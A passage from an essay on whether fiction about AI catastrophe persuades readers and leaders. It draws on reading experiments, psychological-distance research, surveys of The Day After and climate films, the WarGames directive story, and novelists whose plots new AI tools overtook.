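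Their approach is less suited to building support for a long halt in AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits. Someone whose main worry is unemployment could reasonably prefer retraining, or higher taxes on AI companies, to a halt that would delay those benefits. A person who thinks everyone might die has a much stronger reason to accept that delay, but a novel that ends with Ruth's ward does not give readers that reason.

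## How setting and closeness change the way people read

Two novels about the same AI catastrophe could affect readers differently if one is set in a hospital like their own and the other in a city unlike any they know. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by changing a story's setting but not its plot, by changing only what they told readers about the story, or by trying to make a remote danger feel close.

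### From a diner to a space station

In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) ran two experiments on whether people read science fiction differently from realism. Fenton-Hathaway (2018) describes the design in *bad readers or bad sci fi*. About 150 volunteers read a passage of about 1,000 words. One group's passage was set in the ordinary world. The other group's was nearly identical but set on a space station, with an airlock instead of a door and a mess hall instead of a diner. Each passage also had a version that stated what the characters felt, for example that a man called Jim was angry and not embarrassed.

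Readers of the science-fiction passage thought it had less literary merit, made less effort to work out what the characters were thinking, and did worse on a comprehension test. According to Gavaler's own summary, quoted in MetaFilter's *There must be something in books, something we can’t imagine* (2017), they also reported less empathy and less transportation (absorption in the story). The published abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so they may have been too small to matter to a novelist.

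The results on world and plot matter most for stories about AI, because a reader has to follow both to understand how a catastrophe happens. OnFiction's *The Lowbrow Status of Science Fiction* (2018) explains that science-fiction readers worked harder than the other readers to understand the story's world but understood it less well. They put as much effort into understanding the plot as the other readers did, but understood that less well too. Spelling out the characters' feelings improved comprehension in both settings but did not close the gap between them.

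Gavaler thought the airlocks led people to expect a simple story and therefore to read it carelessly. Fenton-Hathaway sums this up as "people who think less of genre fiction will think less with genre fiction". Several commenters on Gavaler's blog objected that changing the architecture does not turn a story into science fiction. Their objection suggests another explanation for the poor comprehension. In most science fiction the invention drives the plot, so readers are right to study it. Here the space station did not affect the plot, and readers who studied it may have had less attention left for what the test asked about.

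### From a daughter to a robot

The follow-up, *The literary genre effect* (Gavaler and Johnson, 2020), used a different story and changed only one word of it. The realist version begins "My daughter is standing behind the bar", and the science-fiction version replaces the daughter with a robot, according to The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*. Gavaler and Johnson also told the 204 participants to expect a story of either high or low literary merit.

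This time the two versions did equally well on literary merit and comprehension, and readers of both made the same effort to understand the characters and plot. The one difference was that people who read about the robot put more effort into understanding the story's world. Among them, those who made the most effort were also the most engaged, intellectually and emotionally.

Gavaler concluded that the first study had been about "non-literary sci-fi" and had revealed little about science fiction in general. The new text was literary, and readers engaged with it even when the introduction set low expectations. On this view, writing quality matters more than genre or the reader's expectations.

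That may be right, but the two studies differ in more than quality. The first moved everything to a space station, while the second put a single robot in an otherwise familiar bar. Readers may cope with one invention but struggle with dozens, however good the prose is. The follow-up could also have missed a modest difference. With about 100 readers for each version, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which would place the average reader of one version above about two-thirds of the readers of the other. It would often have missed a much smaller gap.

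Both explanations favour near-future fiction over stories set in a wholly unfamiliar world. If Ruth's hospital stays as it is and only her scheduling assistant gains new abilities, the story resembles the one about the robot in the bar. The extra attention to the world would also help, since a writer wants readers to notice what the assistant controls.

However, neither study tested this. Gavaler and Johnson did not compare the near future with the present or the distant future, and although one story included a robot, they were not studying how people read about the dangers of AI. They also did not ask whether anyone's beliefs about a risk had changed, and a reader can admire and fully understand a story but still think that nothing like it will ever happen.

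### Telling readers that a story is true

Publishers can also change what readers expect without altering the text. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave Dutch readers one of four short stories by the same young writer. They told half the readers that he wrote about his everyday life and always drew on a real event, and the other half that his stories came from his imagination. The label made no detectable difference to how long people spent reading, how absorbed they were, how much they liked the story or how well they recognised pictures of its events. At least 1,742 people completed each measure, so the study would probably have detected a large effect. Most participants were well educated, their average age was 51, and Hartung and colleagues recruited many of them through websites for people interested in reading.

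In earlier experiments, people who were told that a text came from a newspaper read it faster and remembered better what had happened and in what order, while people who were told it came from a novel remembered the exact wording better. Hartung and colleagues suspect that the labels affected people's reasons for reading more than their beliefs about whether the text was true, because people usually read newspapers for information.

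If so, printing "based on real events" on the cover of Ruth's story would do little, but presenting the same events as a forecast might help readers remember their order. *AI 2027* may have this advantage over a novel. Someone who remembers the order can explain how a theft led to a race, which led to a takeover.

None of this shows whether a label affects persuasion. A 2006 experiment by Melanie Green and colleagues, listed among the references of *Fact or fiction?*, tested this. Its title reports "persuasion parity despite heightened scrutiny of fact", meaning that people examined the text more critically when they thought it was factual, but it persuaded them equally under either label. This fits Harms's argument that readers are less defensive about stories.

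Fiction does not always persuade, though. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* acknowledges that many experiments have found that stories change people's attitudes, but its own test of conspiracy fiction found no such effect. A novel in which an AI company hides a danger from the public could easily strike readers as a conspiracy story.

### Four kinds of distance

Setting also affects how far away an event feels, which psychologists call psychological distance. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) distinguishes four kinds. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time, is far away in place, happens to people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely.

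A story set this year in the reader's own country removes the first two kinds of distance, and an ordinary heroine like Ruth reduces the third. The fourth is harder to reduce, because readers can recognise every corridor in Ruth's hospital and still think AI takeovers happen only in films. Extrapolating from real incidents reduces this fourth kind more than a familiar setting does.

Many psychologists explain the effects of distance with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. People may think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before the wedding they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If the theory is right, setting a catastrophe closer to readers should help them think about it in practical detail.

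Recent evidence for the theory is weak. Calderon and colleagues coordinated 78 laboratories that tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time made people's thinking more abstract by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. The effect was 0.04 for distance in place, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for likelihood. Thinking about people unlike oneself seemed to have the opposite of the predicted effect, but that result disappeared when the researchers accounted for a flaw in the answer options.

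Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blame inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak manipulations of distance, and report a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. The dispute has limited importance for novelists because it concerns whether distance makes thinking more abstract. Calderon and colleagues deliberately left aside whether distance changes what people do. Making a danger feel close might still change minds in another way, such as by persuading people that it affects them.

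### The As-If Machine

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in two experiments, reported in *The As-If Machine*. They built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening in which the event affects them, and, whenever they pause, suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. The program supplied most of the concrete detail, and the participants supplied most of the feelings.

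The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a medical appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

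The second experiment followed the same plan, with 894 people and a cyberattack on satellites as the issue. The ready-made story was an account of such an attack from a NATO workshop. After each experiment, participants reported how close the issue felt and what they thought about policy. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the people who wrote about the issue scored than each comparison group.

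| Issue | Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellites far more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is most likely because people had already made up their minds about science funding. The news had covered it about 30 times as much as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. In the first experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject, just as newcomers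 had changed their estimates the most at Soares's Harvard talk.

The researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and differences in how the two experiments measured attitudes may also have mattered. The first used only two questions, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. Someone who has just written about waiting 14 months for a doctor has little reason to give a higher answer. The second used seven questions, most of them directly about spending, priorities and voting.

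If settled opinions were the reason, the growing news coverage of rogue AI has made a novelist's task harder in one respect, because more readers will already have an opinion about the premise, though more will also find it believable.

The participants' comments point to two problems that a novelist would also face. Precise details helped some people imagine the event, but others rejected them. The 14-month wait was among both the most praised and the most criticised features of the first experiment. In the second experiment, more than a third of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The other problem was that people could become so involved in their own troubles that they lost sight of the cause. About one in six complaints about the satellite stories was that they portrayed disruption to the participant's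 life without explaining how the attack had caused it or what policy could have prevented it. A novel that stays close to Ruth could have the same weakness.

Writing the stories also showed people what they depend on without noticing. Many participants had not realised that card payments and navigation rely on satellites until they tried to write about an evening without satellites. A novelist could similarly show readers how they depend on the software that runs hospitals and power grids.

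In a further analysis of both experiments, readers' sense that the issue was relevant to their own lives accounted for more of the change in attitudes than transportation did. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that a gripping story may not change readers' attitudes if they think it has nothing to do with them. The lower transportation in Gavaler and Johnson's first study therefore seems less of a concern.

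This only partly supports using contemporary fiction. The participants' stories had a familiar setting, as contemporary fiction does, because they wrote about their own present-day lives. But the events were hypothetical, so the stories were speculative. Nobody wrote about a satellite attack in a distant future, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the present-day setting contributed. A printed novel also can't mention each reader's own job and commute. The participants answered the questions immediately after writing, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not check whether the effects lasted.

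### Whether bringing climate change closer works

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether people do more about a danger that feels close. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) provides one of the better results suggesting that they do. Before the 2023 wildfire season, an Australian bank emailed 12,985 customers in at-risk areas about protecting their homes. Half the emails, chosen at random, named the customer's suburb. Of the customers who received these, 0.96% clicked a link to learn more, compared with 0.48% of the others.

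Naming the suburb doubled the rate, but that result rests on small numbers, 62 people and 31. The experiment also measured interest in protecting one's own house from a familiar danger. Someone who clears the gutters before a fire benefits directly, while a reader worried about AI can do little alone except support a policy.

A larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 ways of communicating about climate change in 63 countries. Nobel and Hiscox report that, among 59,440 participants, making climate change feel closer did more than any other approach to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. The approach that most increased support for policies also reduced distance, by strengthening people's sense of connection with future generations.

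Other researchers are more skeptical. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, finds little evidence in earlier work that reducing distance is effective on its own, and notes that many of the supporting findings are correlations. People who feel close to climate change may already care about it, so making it feel close to others might not make them care. *Climate Change From a Distance* gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. Thinking about something from a distance can help people plan for the long term and act on their deepest values, and a story full of immediate detail might interfere with that kind of thinking.

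Closeness may also work only in combination with something else. The review *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which neither making the problem feel imminent nor appealing to social norms had an effect alone. Together they increased both people's intentions to act and the actions they reported taking in the following weeks.

If the same is true of AI, Sasi's proposed story about someone who worries about the end of the world among people who don't might teach readers that worrying is unusual. The story would still be realistic, and a writer could keep the lonely heroine but have her meet a few others who are already doing something.

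### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared present-day and speculative versions of the same AI catastrophe story. Only speculative fiction can show the catastrophe, so a simple comparison with contemporary fiction would change the harm as well as the setting, and researchers could not tell which one caused any difference in readers' responses.

They could separate them by writing four versions of Ruth's story:

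- Ruth's hospital in the present, ending with the death on the ward
- Ruth's hospital in the present, ending with a permanent AI takeover
- a hospital in an unfamiliar city in 2060, ending with the death on the ward
- a hospital in an unfamiliar city in 2060, ending with a permanent AI takeover

Only the first is contemporary fiction. Comparing the two takeover stories would show the effect of the setting, and comparing the two present-day stories would show the effect of the catastrophe. A fifth group would read an unrelated story of the same length. All the versions would need the same heroine and label. The researchers would assign readers to them at random. Because Gavaler and Johnson's result changed when they changed the text, the researchers should also repeat the comparison with stories by several writers.

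Researchers could measure belief by reusing the question about extinction that Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience. The two also asked how confident people were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. The last question would be more useful with the general public than it was at Harvard, where 93% agreed before the talk began. Researchers should also ask readers to explain in their own words why nobody in the story could switch the system off, to see whether they understood the danger or were only frightened.

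The researchers would ask these questions right after the reading and again about four weeks later, because the first answers might reflect a mood that soon passes. The effect could also grow if readers remember the takeover but forget that it came from a story.

Such a study would have to recruit about 4,100 people. This assumes that the true difference between two versions is 0.16 standard deviations, the effect Ashkinaze and colleagues found on attitudes to science funding when they compared writing with reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the researchers would need about 610 readers of each version to answer the later questions. The total allows for five groups and for a quarter of the participants failing to return.

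If the two takeover stories changed beliefs equally, writers could choose either setting. If the present-day story changed them more, the case for a familiar setting would be much stronger, but that story would still be speculative fiction. The best result for contemporary fiction would be if readers of the first version, which doesn't depict a takeover, also came to think one more likely.

Paid participants usually finish what researchers give them, whereas people who buy a novel can abandon it after ten pages. Researchers could allow for this by paying everyone in full, letting them stop whenever they like and recording how far they get.

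## What earlier disaster fiction did to publics and leaders

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers did study a film similar to one of its four stories, the one about a present-day hospital that ends in catastrophe. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the surrounding area. The film was speculative because no such war had happened, but it contained no invented technology and was set in the America of 1983.

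### An ordinary town in Kansas

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, more than had ever watched a television film, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Brandon Stoddard, the executive who conceived the film, wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary people, not what it would be like in the president's bunker. Much of the first half could therefore come from a contemporary novel. A farming family plans a daughter's wedding while the news from Germany gets worse. A doctor and his wife lie in bed and reassure each other by remembering that the Cuban Missile Crisis ended peacefully. When the missiles hit, the bridegroom dies in a fireball on his way home, and the bride and the doctor later get radiation sickness.

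Nicholas Meyer, the director, chose television because he wanted to reach people who did not already agree with him. He had in mind someone who had sat down to watch an old comedy, "the guy who's waiting for *The Flying Nun* to come on". The Midwestern setting suited that aim, though the film showed only a narrow range of ordinary people. One reviewer pointed out that everyone in it was middle class or richer, and almost all the characters are white and Christian.

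Surveys from the time suggest that the film had less influence than some people now credit it with. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) interviews David Craig, a television producer and professor whose book on the film is subtitled *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. Trippenbach and colleagues advise against talking to the public about extinction, but they list the film among those that mobilised people.

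### What the surveys found

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of attempts to measure the film's effects. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and expected it to be worse. They were more pessimistic about food, medical care, the number of survivors and the chance of rebuilding the country. These were the film's main subjects, so it did convey what the catastrophe would be like. However, the extra attention faded after several weeks.

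Several studies, some conducted within minutes of the broadcast and others months later, found no effect on viewers' attitudes to arms control or defence spending. Support for arms control had little room to grow, since about 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. The film also took no position on what governments should do and showed viewers nothing they could do themselves.

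Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They too found no change in views on weapons or war. The one surprise was that, if the survey is right, the film increased support for President Ronald Reagan. Meyer had told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", because Reagan's officials had said that Americans could easily survive a nuclear war.

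Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They argued that opinion polls had missed most of what changed because the questions were about government policy. After the broadcast, respondents thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less eager to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent one, but were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had seen the film.

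Fiske reports essentially no effect on how likely people thought a war was or on their sense of political power, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that both changed. Interviewing the same people twice can reveal shifts that a comparison of separate groups would miss, but answering questions about nuclear war may keep people thinking about it, which alone could change their second answers. The stronger intentions led to little action. Some people called an antinuclear phone line, mainly for information, and Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to the government, although Overpeck reports that the White House needed a day to count its calls.

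Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Almost everyone had heard the argument about it before it aired. Antinuclear groups had organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides, and members of one doctors' organisation appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the day of the broadcast. Conservatives called the film propaganda. ABC followed it with a live debate that included Henry Kissinger and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The surveys therefore measured the effects of a national argument as well as the film itself, and a novel about AI that nobody argues about should not be expected to produce the same results.

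The argument over the film also shaped what viewers saw in it. A television news programme followed the Levy family, who supported nuclear deterrence, and the Barton family, who wanted a freeze. The Levys thought the film was propaganda meant to stop Americans defending themselves, and the Bartons thought it was a slap in the face for the complacent. Neither family could point to a scene that supported or contradicted its views.

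### Whether Hiroshima made the difference

Trippenbach and colleagues expect readers to object that *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, succeeded even though their advice assumes that people turn away from talk of extinction. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. Schoolchildren learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people could remember the firebombing of cities in the Second World War, but nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

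Fiske's review offers little support for the idea that memory gave the film its force. Americans seem to have had few concrete pictures of nuclear war to draw on. When asked what one would be like, they mostly described ruined buildings and general annihilation. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," said one. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. Beliefs about nuclear war also barely differed by age, although only older people could remember the bombing. After the film, young people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

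An earlier study gives another reason for doubt. In 1970, researchers measured the effects of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the actual bombings. It made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their policy preferences. The fictional drama set in Kansas had much the same effects.

The footnote is right, however, that a novelist writing about an AI takeover has to explain what killed people. Meyer could show the explosion and move on to its victims because everyone in 1983 knew that one bomb could destroy a city.

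The surveys found that *The Day After* did not change public opinion on nuclear policy. That leaves less success to attribute to Hiroshima, which also weakens the point the footnote was meant to answer.

### Climate films and climate novels

In the much less realistic *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), ocean currents fail and a new ice age overtakes the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, treated the film's release as a natural experiment and ran national surveys a week before it opened, three weeks after and four months after. In an account published by The State of SIE, he says the film significantly affected moviegoers' beliefs about climate change, their sense of the risk, their policy priorities and what they intended to do. It also affected how they intended to vote, apparently because it made the Bush administration look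 bad.

A Hollywood spectacle thus seems to have changed political views where *The Day After* did not. One reason may be that far fewer people had settled opinions about climate change in 2004 than about nuclear weapons in 1983. Another is that people chose whether to buy a ticket, and those who did may have been easier to persuade. In either case, the film affected its audience despite its improbable plot.

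A film's effects may be brief, though. Howell followed British viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, in which a survivor in 2055 looks back at footage of real people from the 2000s and wonders why nobody acted. The film initially made viewers more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could do something. None of these increases measurably lasted over the long term, and people who intended to act did not always do so. Writers considering a similar survivor for Ruth's story may therefore find that the device works well at first but has little lasting effect.

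Research on climate novels suggests something similar. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, by the fiction writer Tim Underwood, describes surveys by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson in which readers who were already concerned about climate change became alarmed, and readers who were merely aware of it became concerned. People who thought it was a hoax seldom read such novels and did not change their minds when they did. Characters the readers could identify with, in places they recognised, may have helped to make the future feel real. But many of the books left people feeling helpless, which can make them do less.

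Some readers also drew lessons that had little to do with the climate. At the end of one novel, a viewpoint character betrays and murders another. Conservative and moderate readers concluded that you can't trust anyone and should be grateful for small things. They tended to identify with a rich and ruthless male character rather than with the journalist or the poor immigrant.

Underwood's best evidence on how long a book's influence lasts concerns a nonfiction book, *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, about where food comes from. Psychology students whose university had assigned it to them moved towards the author's views. A year later, most of their opinions again matched those of students who had not read it.

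If a story's effect lasts for weeks, much depends on what happens during that time. Fiske found that people who campaigned against nuclear weapons differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about the subject constantly and believing they could make a difference. She therefore advised pairing frightening messages with actions that ordinary people can take and believe will work. A novel can't easily do this without reading like a campaign leaflet, but campaigners can have such actions ready to suggest to its readers.

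### What Reagan wrote after seeing *The Day After*

A story that leaves the public unmoved could still matter if it reaches someone in power. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war.

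That is first-hand evidence that the film upset a president, but it doesn't show that the film changed his policy, because he thought it supported the policy he already had. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by saying it showed why his administration should carry on. Secretary of State George Shultz made roughly that argument on ABC straight after the film. The United States went ahead with deploying its missiles in Europe, and Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

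Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union did soften later, but other influences could explain the change without the film. The same diary entry describes a "most sobering" briefing on what the United States would do in a nuclear attack. It also shows that he already thought the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone should reassure them. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes an outline for an earlier briefing, which warned that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show Reagan responding to intelligence about Soviet fears during the war scare of 1983. He wondered whether "they are scared of us" and wanted to talk to them face to face.

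### *WarGames* and the question Reagan asked

The best-documented case of a film leading to a policy is *WarGames*, which Reagan saw on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinking he has found a new game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan interrupted a meeting about missiles four days later to recount the plot, then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

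The film was set in its own time, and the break-in was realistic. The screenwriters had taken their doubts about it to Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had helped design software for the military command in the film. Ware, who had been warning about such weaknesses since 1967, told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film's other main element, an artificial intelligence that has access to nuclear missiles and cannot tell a game from a war, did not exist. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to work on the hacking, not on the AI.

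Even here, the film was only one cause. According to Kaplan (2016), Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, supplied Vessey's answer and was the main author of the directive. Latham already knew about the problem, and the president's attention gave him a chance to act on it. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a text of such a directive, has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, less than three months after the screening. If the date is correct, officials either wrote the text very quickly or had started before the screening.

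The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by discussing advances in microelectronics. Congress was also interested, and the government's auditors at GAO testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was in line with a House subcommittee's main recommendations.

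The result did not last either. The directive put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computers throughout the country. Defenders of civil liberties in Congress objected, and the subject disappeared from high-level politics for about twelve years. *WarGames* probably hastened a policy that experts already wanted. A novelist could hope to do the same for AI, since many researchers have proposals ready, but the film's effect on policy depended on people like Ware and Latham.

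### Hancock and Biden

The evidence for two more recent stories about leaders is much weaker. A reader commenting on Harms's essay says that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion* (2011). The comment links to a social media post by the radio station LBC, not to a record of how the government made the decision. The film is set in the present, with an invented virus but familiar medicine, and shows officials allocating scarce vaccine by lottery.

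If the story is true, the film helped a minister imagine the next stage of a disaster that had already begun. That is useful, but different from persuading someone that a disaster is coming. Advice from scientists, competition from other buyers and the chance that some vaccines would fail also gave the minister good reasons to order more.

Harms says that Joe Biden "reportedly" grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*. The film, released in 2023, puts a rogue AI beyond any existing technology into an otherwise contemporary spy story. It would be the most relevant example, because its speculative element is what supposedly worried the president. But the researchers' and executives' statement about extinction had appeared a few weeks before the film opened, and Biden had advisers who followed the subject. Without his own account or a record of his earlier views, nobody can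 tell whether the film first made him worry about AI or vividly illustrated a concern he already had.

All four films are set close to the present, but leaders also respond to stories about the distant or the fantastic. Harms reports that Reagan repeatedly told Colin Powell and Mikhail Gorbachev that an alien invasion would bring their countries together, an idea associated with his love of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Four examples are too few to show which setting works better, and people remembered these because they make good anecdotes.

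### Whether fiction should try to steer events

Underwood collected such examples to work out when fiction makes a difference, and describes four ways it can. A story can make people who already agree care much more, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did for northerners who disliked slavery. It can create sympathy for a group that readers had ignored, or introduce an unfamiliar worldview. It can also gather a community, as *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* did. The change in opinion then has to reach politics through an influential individual or a mass movement. Underwood thinks it often fails to, because passionate readers belong to a side that lacks the votes or because opponents never read the book.

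Two of the essay's strongest examples, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's exposé of the American meat industry, are contemporary fiction about harms that already existed. Because readers could check those harms and lawmakers could ban them, the novels are good precedents for a novel about Ruth's understaffed ward but poor ones for a novel about extinction.

A closer precedent for fiction about extinction is an 1871 story about a German invasion of Britain, which urged the country to prepare for war. The Liberal government strongly disliked the idea. Twenty years later both parties supported paying for such preparations, though much else had changed by then. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years could not wait that long.

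Underwood also uses *The Day After* to argue for avoiding party politics, saying that Republicans did not need to treat the film as an attack because it simply showed ordinary Americans dying. Many treated it as one anyway. The evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal time on ABC, and Reagan called the film propaganda in his diary. Leaving politics out of the script let the White House adopt the film's message, but it also made that message compatible with almost any policy.

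The novelist Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, told Big Think that fiction should not be "a tool to steer the real world", and that he does not think science fiction can influence society's direction. He said he writes only to entertain, and that morals in stories annoy him and spoil his immersion.

These are separate claims. The second is too strong, given *WarGames*, although that film was also first-rate entertainment. The first is partly about craft, and there the evidence supports Weir. Underwood notes that teenagers mock stories that are obviously meant to improve them, and readers looking for a message start deciding whether they are allowed to disbelieve it. Weir's objection applies to a writer who would keep a dull chapter because it explains the risk correctly, but not to one who is worried about AI and puts the story first.

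Another reason for caution is that stories can steer people the wrong way. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a novel of 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it as mere fiction, but he remembered it in 1933, when another scientist dismissed the idea of nuclear power and Szilard set out to prove him wrong. In the same set of interviews, Cory Doctorow said his first novel was about how horrible an economy based on reputation would be, but many readers had written to tell him they were going to build the technology. A frightening novel about superintelligence might likewise inspire some readers to work on it.

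The author David Brin takes the opposite view to Weir. He says retired officers have testified that films and novels such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach* led to changes that helped prevent accidental war. This is possible, but it is hard to check what prevented a war that never happened.

### The stories nobody remembers

Lists like Underwood's and Harms's are subject to survivorship bias because they start with works that people believe changed something and leave out works that changed nothing. Suppose studios and publishers release 500 stories about some danger, and five of them influence a law. The writer of the next story should expect a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing the same, even though an essay about those five would make fiction look powerful.

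Nuclear fiction from the early 1980s illustrates what is missing. *Testament*, which reached cinemas a month after *The Day After*, follows the people of a small Californian town as radiation kills them. Neither Underwood nor Harms mentions it, despite its similar subject and setting. They also leave out *World War III*, a miniseries NBC showed in 1982, and *Threads*, a British film from 1984. Any of these may have affected viewers deeply, but *The Day After* stood out for its audience of 100 million and weeks of controversy, which a writer can't put into a script.

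The same bias applies to individual viewers. Reagan often watched a film after dinner, and Kaplan says that Vessey had grown used to his odd questions, but the story leaves out the films that prompted nothing. Harms concedes that for every person who chose a career because of a novel, several others chose theirs for different reasons. He also wonders whether his love of *Dune* and his interest in superintelligence come from the same temperament, in which case the book may have changed little.

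Researchers began surveying the effects of *The Day After* before anyone knew what they would be. They found gloomier expectations, a few weeks of extra attention and no shift in views on policy, even though the film is among the most famous examples of fiction said to have changed the world. Most of the other famous examples have no such surveys, and their effects have probably been exaggerated in the retelling too.

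The bias can also hide real effects, so it does not show that fiction achieves nothing. A story that influenced a million people very slightly, or that worked over decades, would produce no anecdote. To estimate how often fiction has an effect, researchers could list every novel and film about AI catastrophe released in a given year, before anyone knows which will become famous, and follow the audiences of a random sample.

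## How fast stories about AI go out of date

Alma Katsu, who used to assess emerging technologies for the CIA, was finishing revisions to *Incarnate*, a horror novel about social media, when OpenAI's Sora threatened its premise. The heroine, Dorothy, is a failed influencer who learns to make fake video and puts a beautiful woman she has invented on the internet. The plot depends on nobody else having that skill. In *Alma Katsu on Thrillers, Deepfakes, and Keeping Up with New Technology*, Katsu (2026) recalls that publication was still over a year away when Sora made the news. Sora made video from a written description, so anyone could now do something like what Dorothy does.

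Katsu seems to have dealt with Sora by putting it in the book. In Circulating Ideas' *Alma Katsu*, a podcast interview from before publication, the host points out that the novel mentions Sora "and now Sora's gone". When he asks whether she had to keep rewriting as the world changed, Katsu replies that people who work in emerging technologies get used to it. OpenAI withdrew Sora, which had nearly made the plot obsolete, on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on the company's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). That was almost five months before the novel's publication date of 22 September, as given in NetGalley's *Incarnate* (2026). Sora may become current again, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company wants to bring it back.

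Dorothy's temptation has aged better than the software. She accepts a stranger's offer of success without asking what she will have to give up, and Katsu thinks everyone gets a smaller version of that offer on social media every day, such as 50,000 followers for ten dollars.

Events overtook the German novelist Karl Olsberg's fiction more slowly. His first novel, *Das System* (2007), was a bestseller about an AI that gets out of control. Olsberg says he had no idea then how that could happen, so the book was "highly speculative science fiction". He later took part in a training programme on AI safety, which made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He then wrote *Virtua*, in which a psychologist joins a Berlin company racing to build such an AI, and the company may trust its own system too much. Around the time he shared a draft online in early 2023, someone else published an account of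 how a chatbot had "hacked" his own mind, much as the AI in *Virtua* does to a character.

Sora threatened Katsu's plot, which depended on Dorothy's skill being rare. The chatbot story helped Olsberg's plot because he wanted readers to believe that such things could happen. A warning can become more convincing as real events come to resemble it, although Olsberg wrote that he still hoped *Virtua* would remain science fiction.

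### Scoring older stories against real AI

Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, tried to work out which older stories came closest to the AI that people eventually built. Yu listed 15 features of AI's development: five about how developers made it, six about what it could do and four about how people came to use it. Yu gave each story 0 to 5 points for each feature and combined these into a score out of 100.

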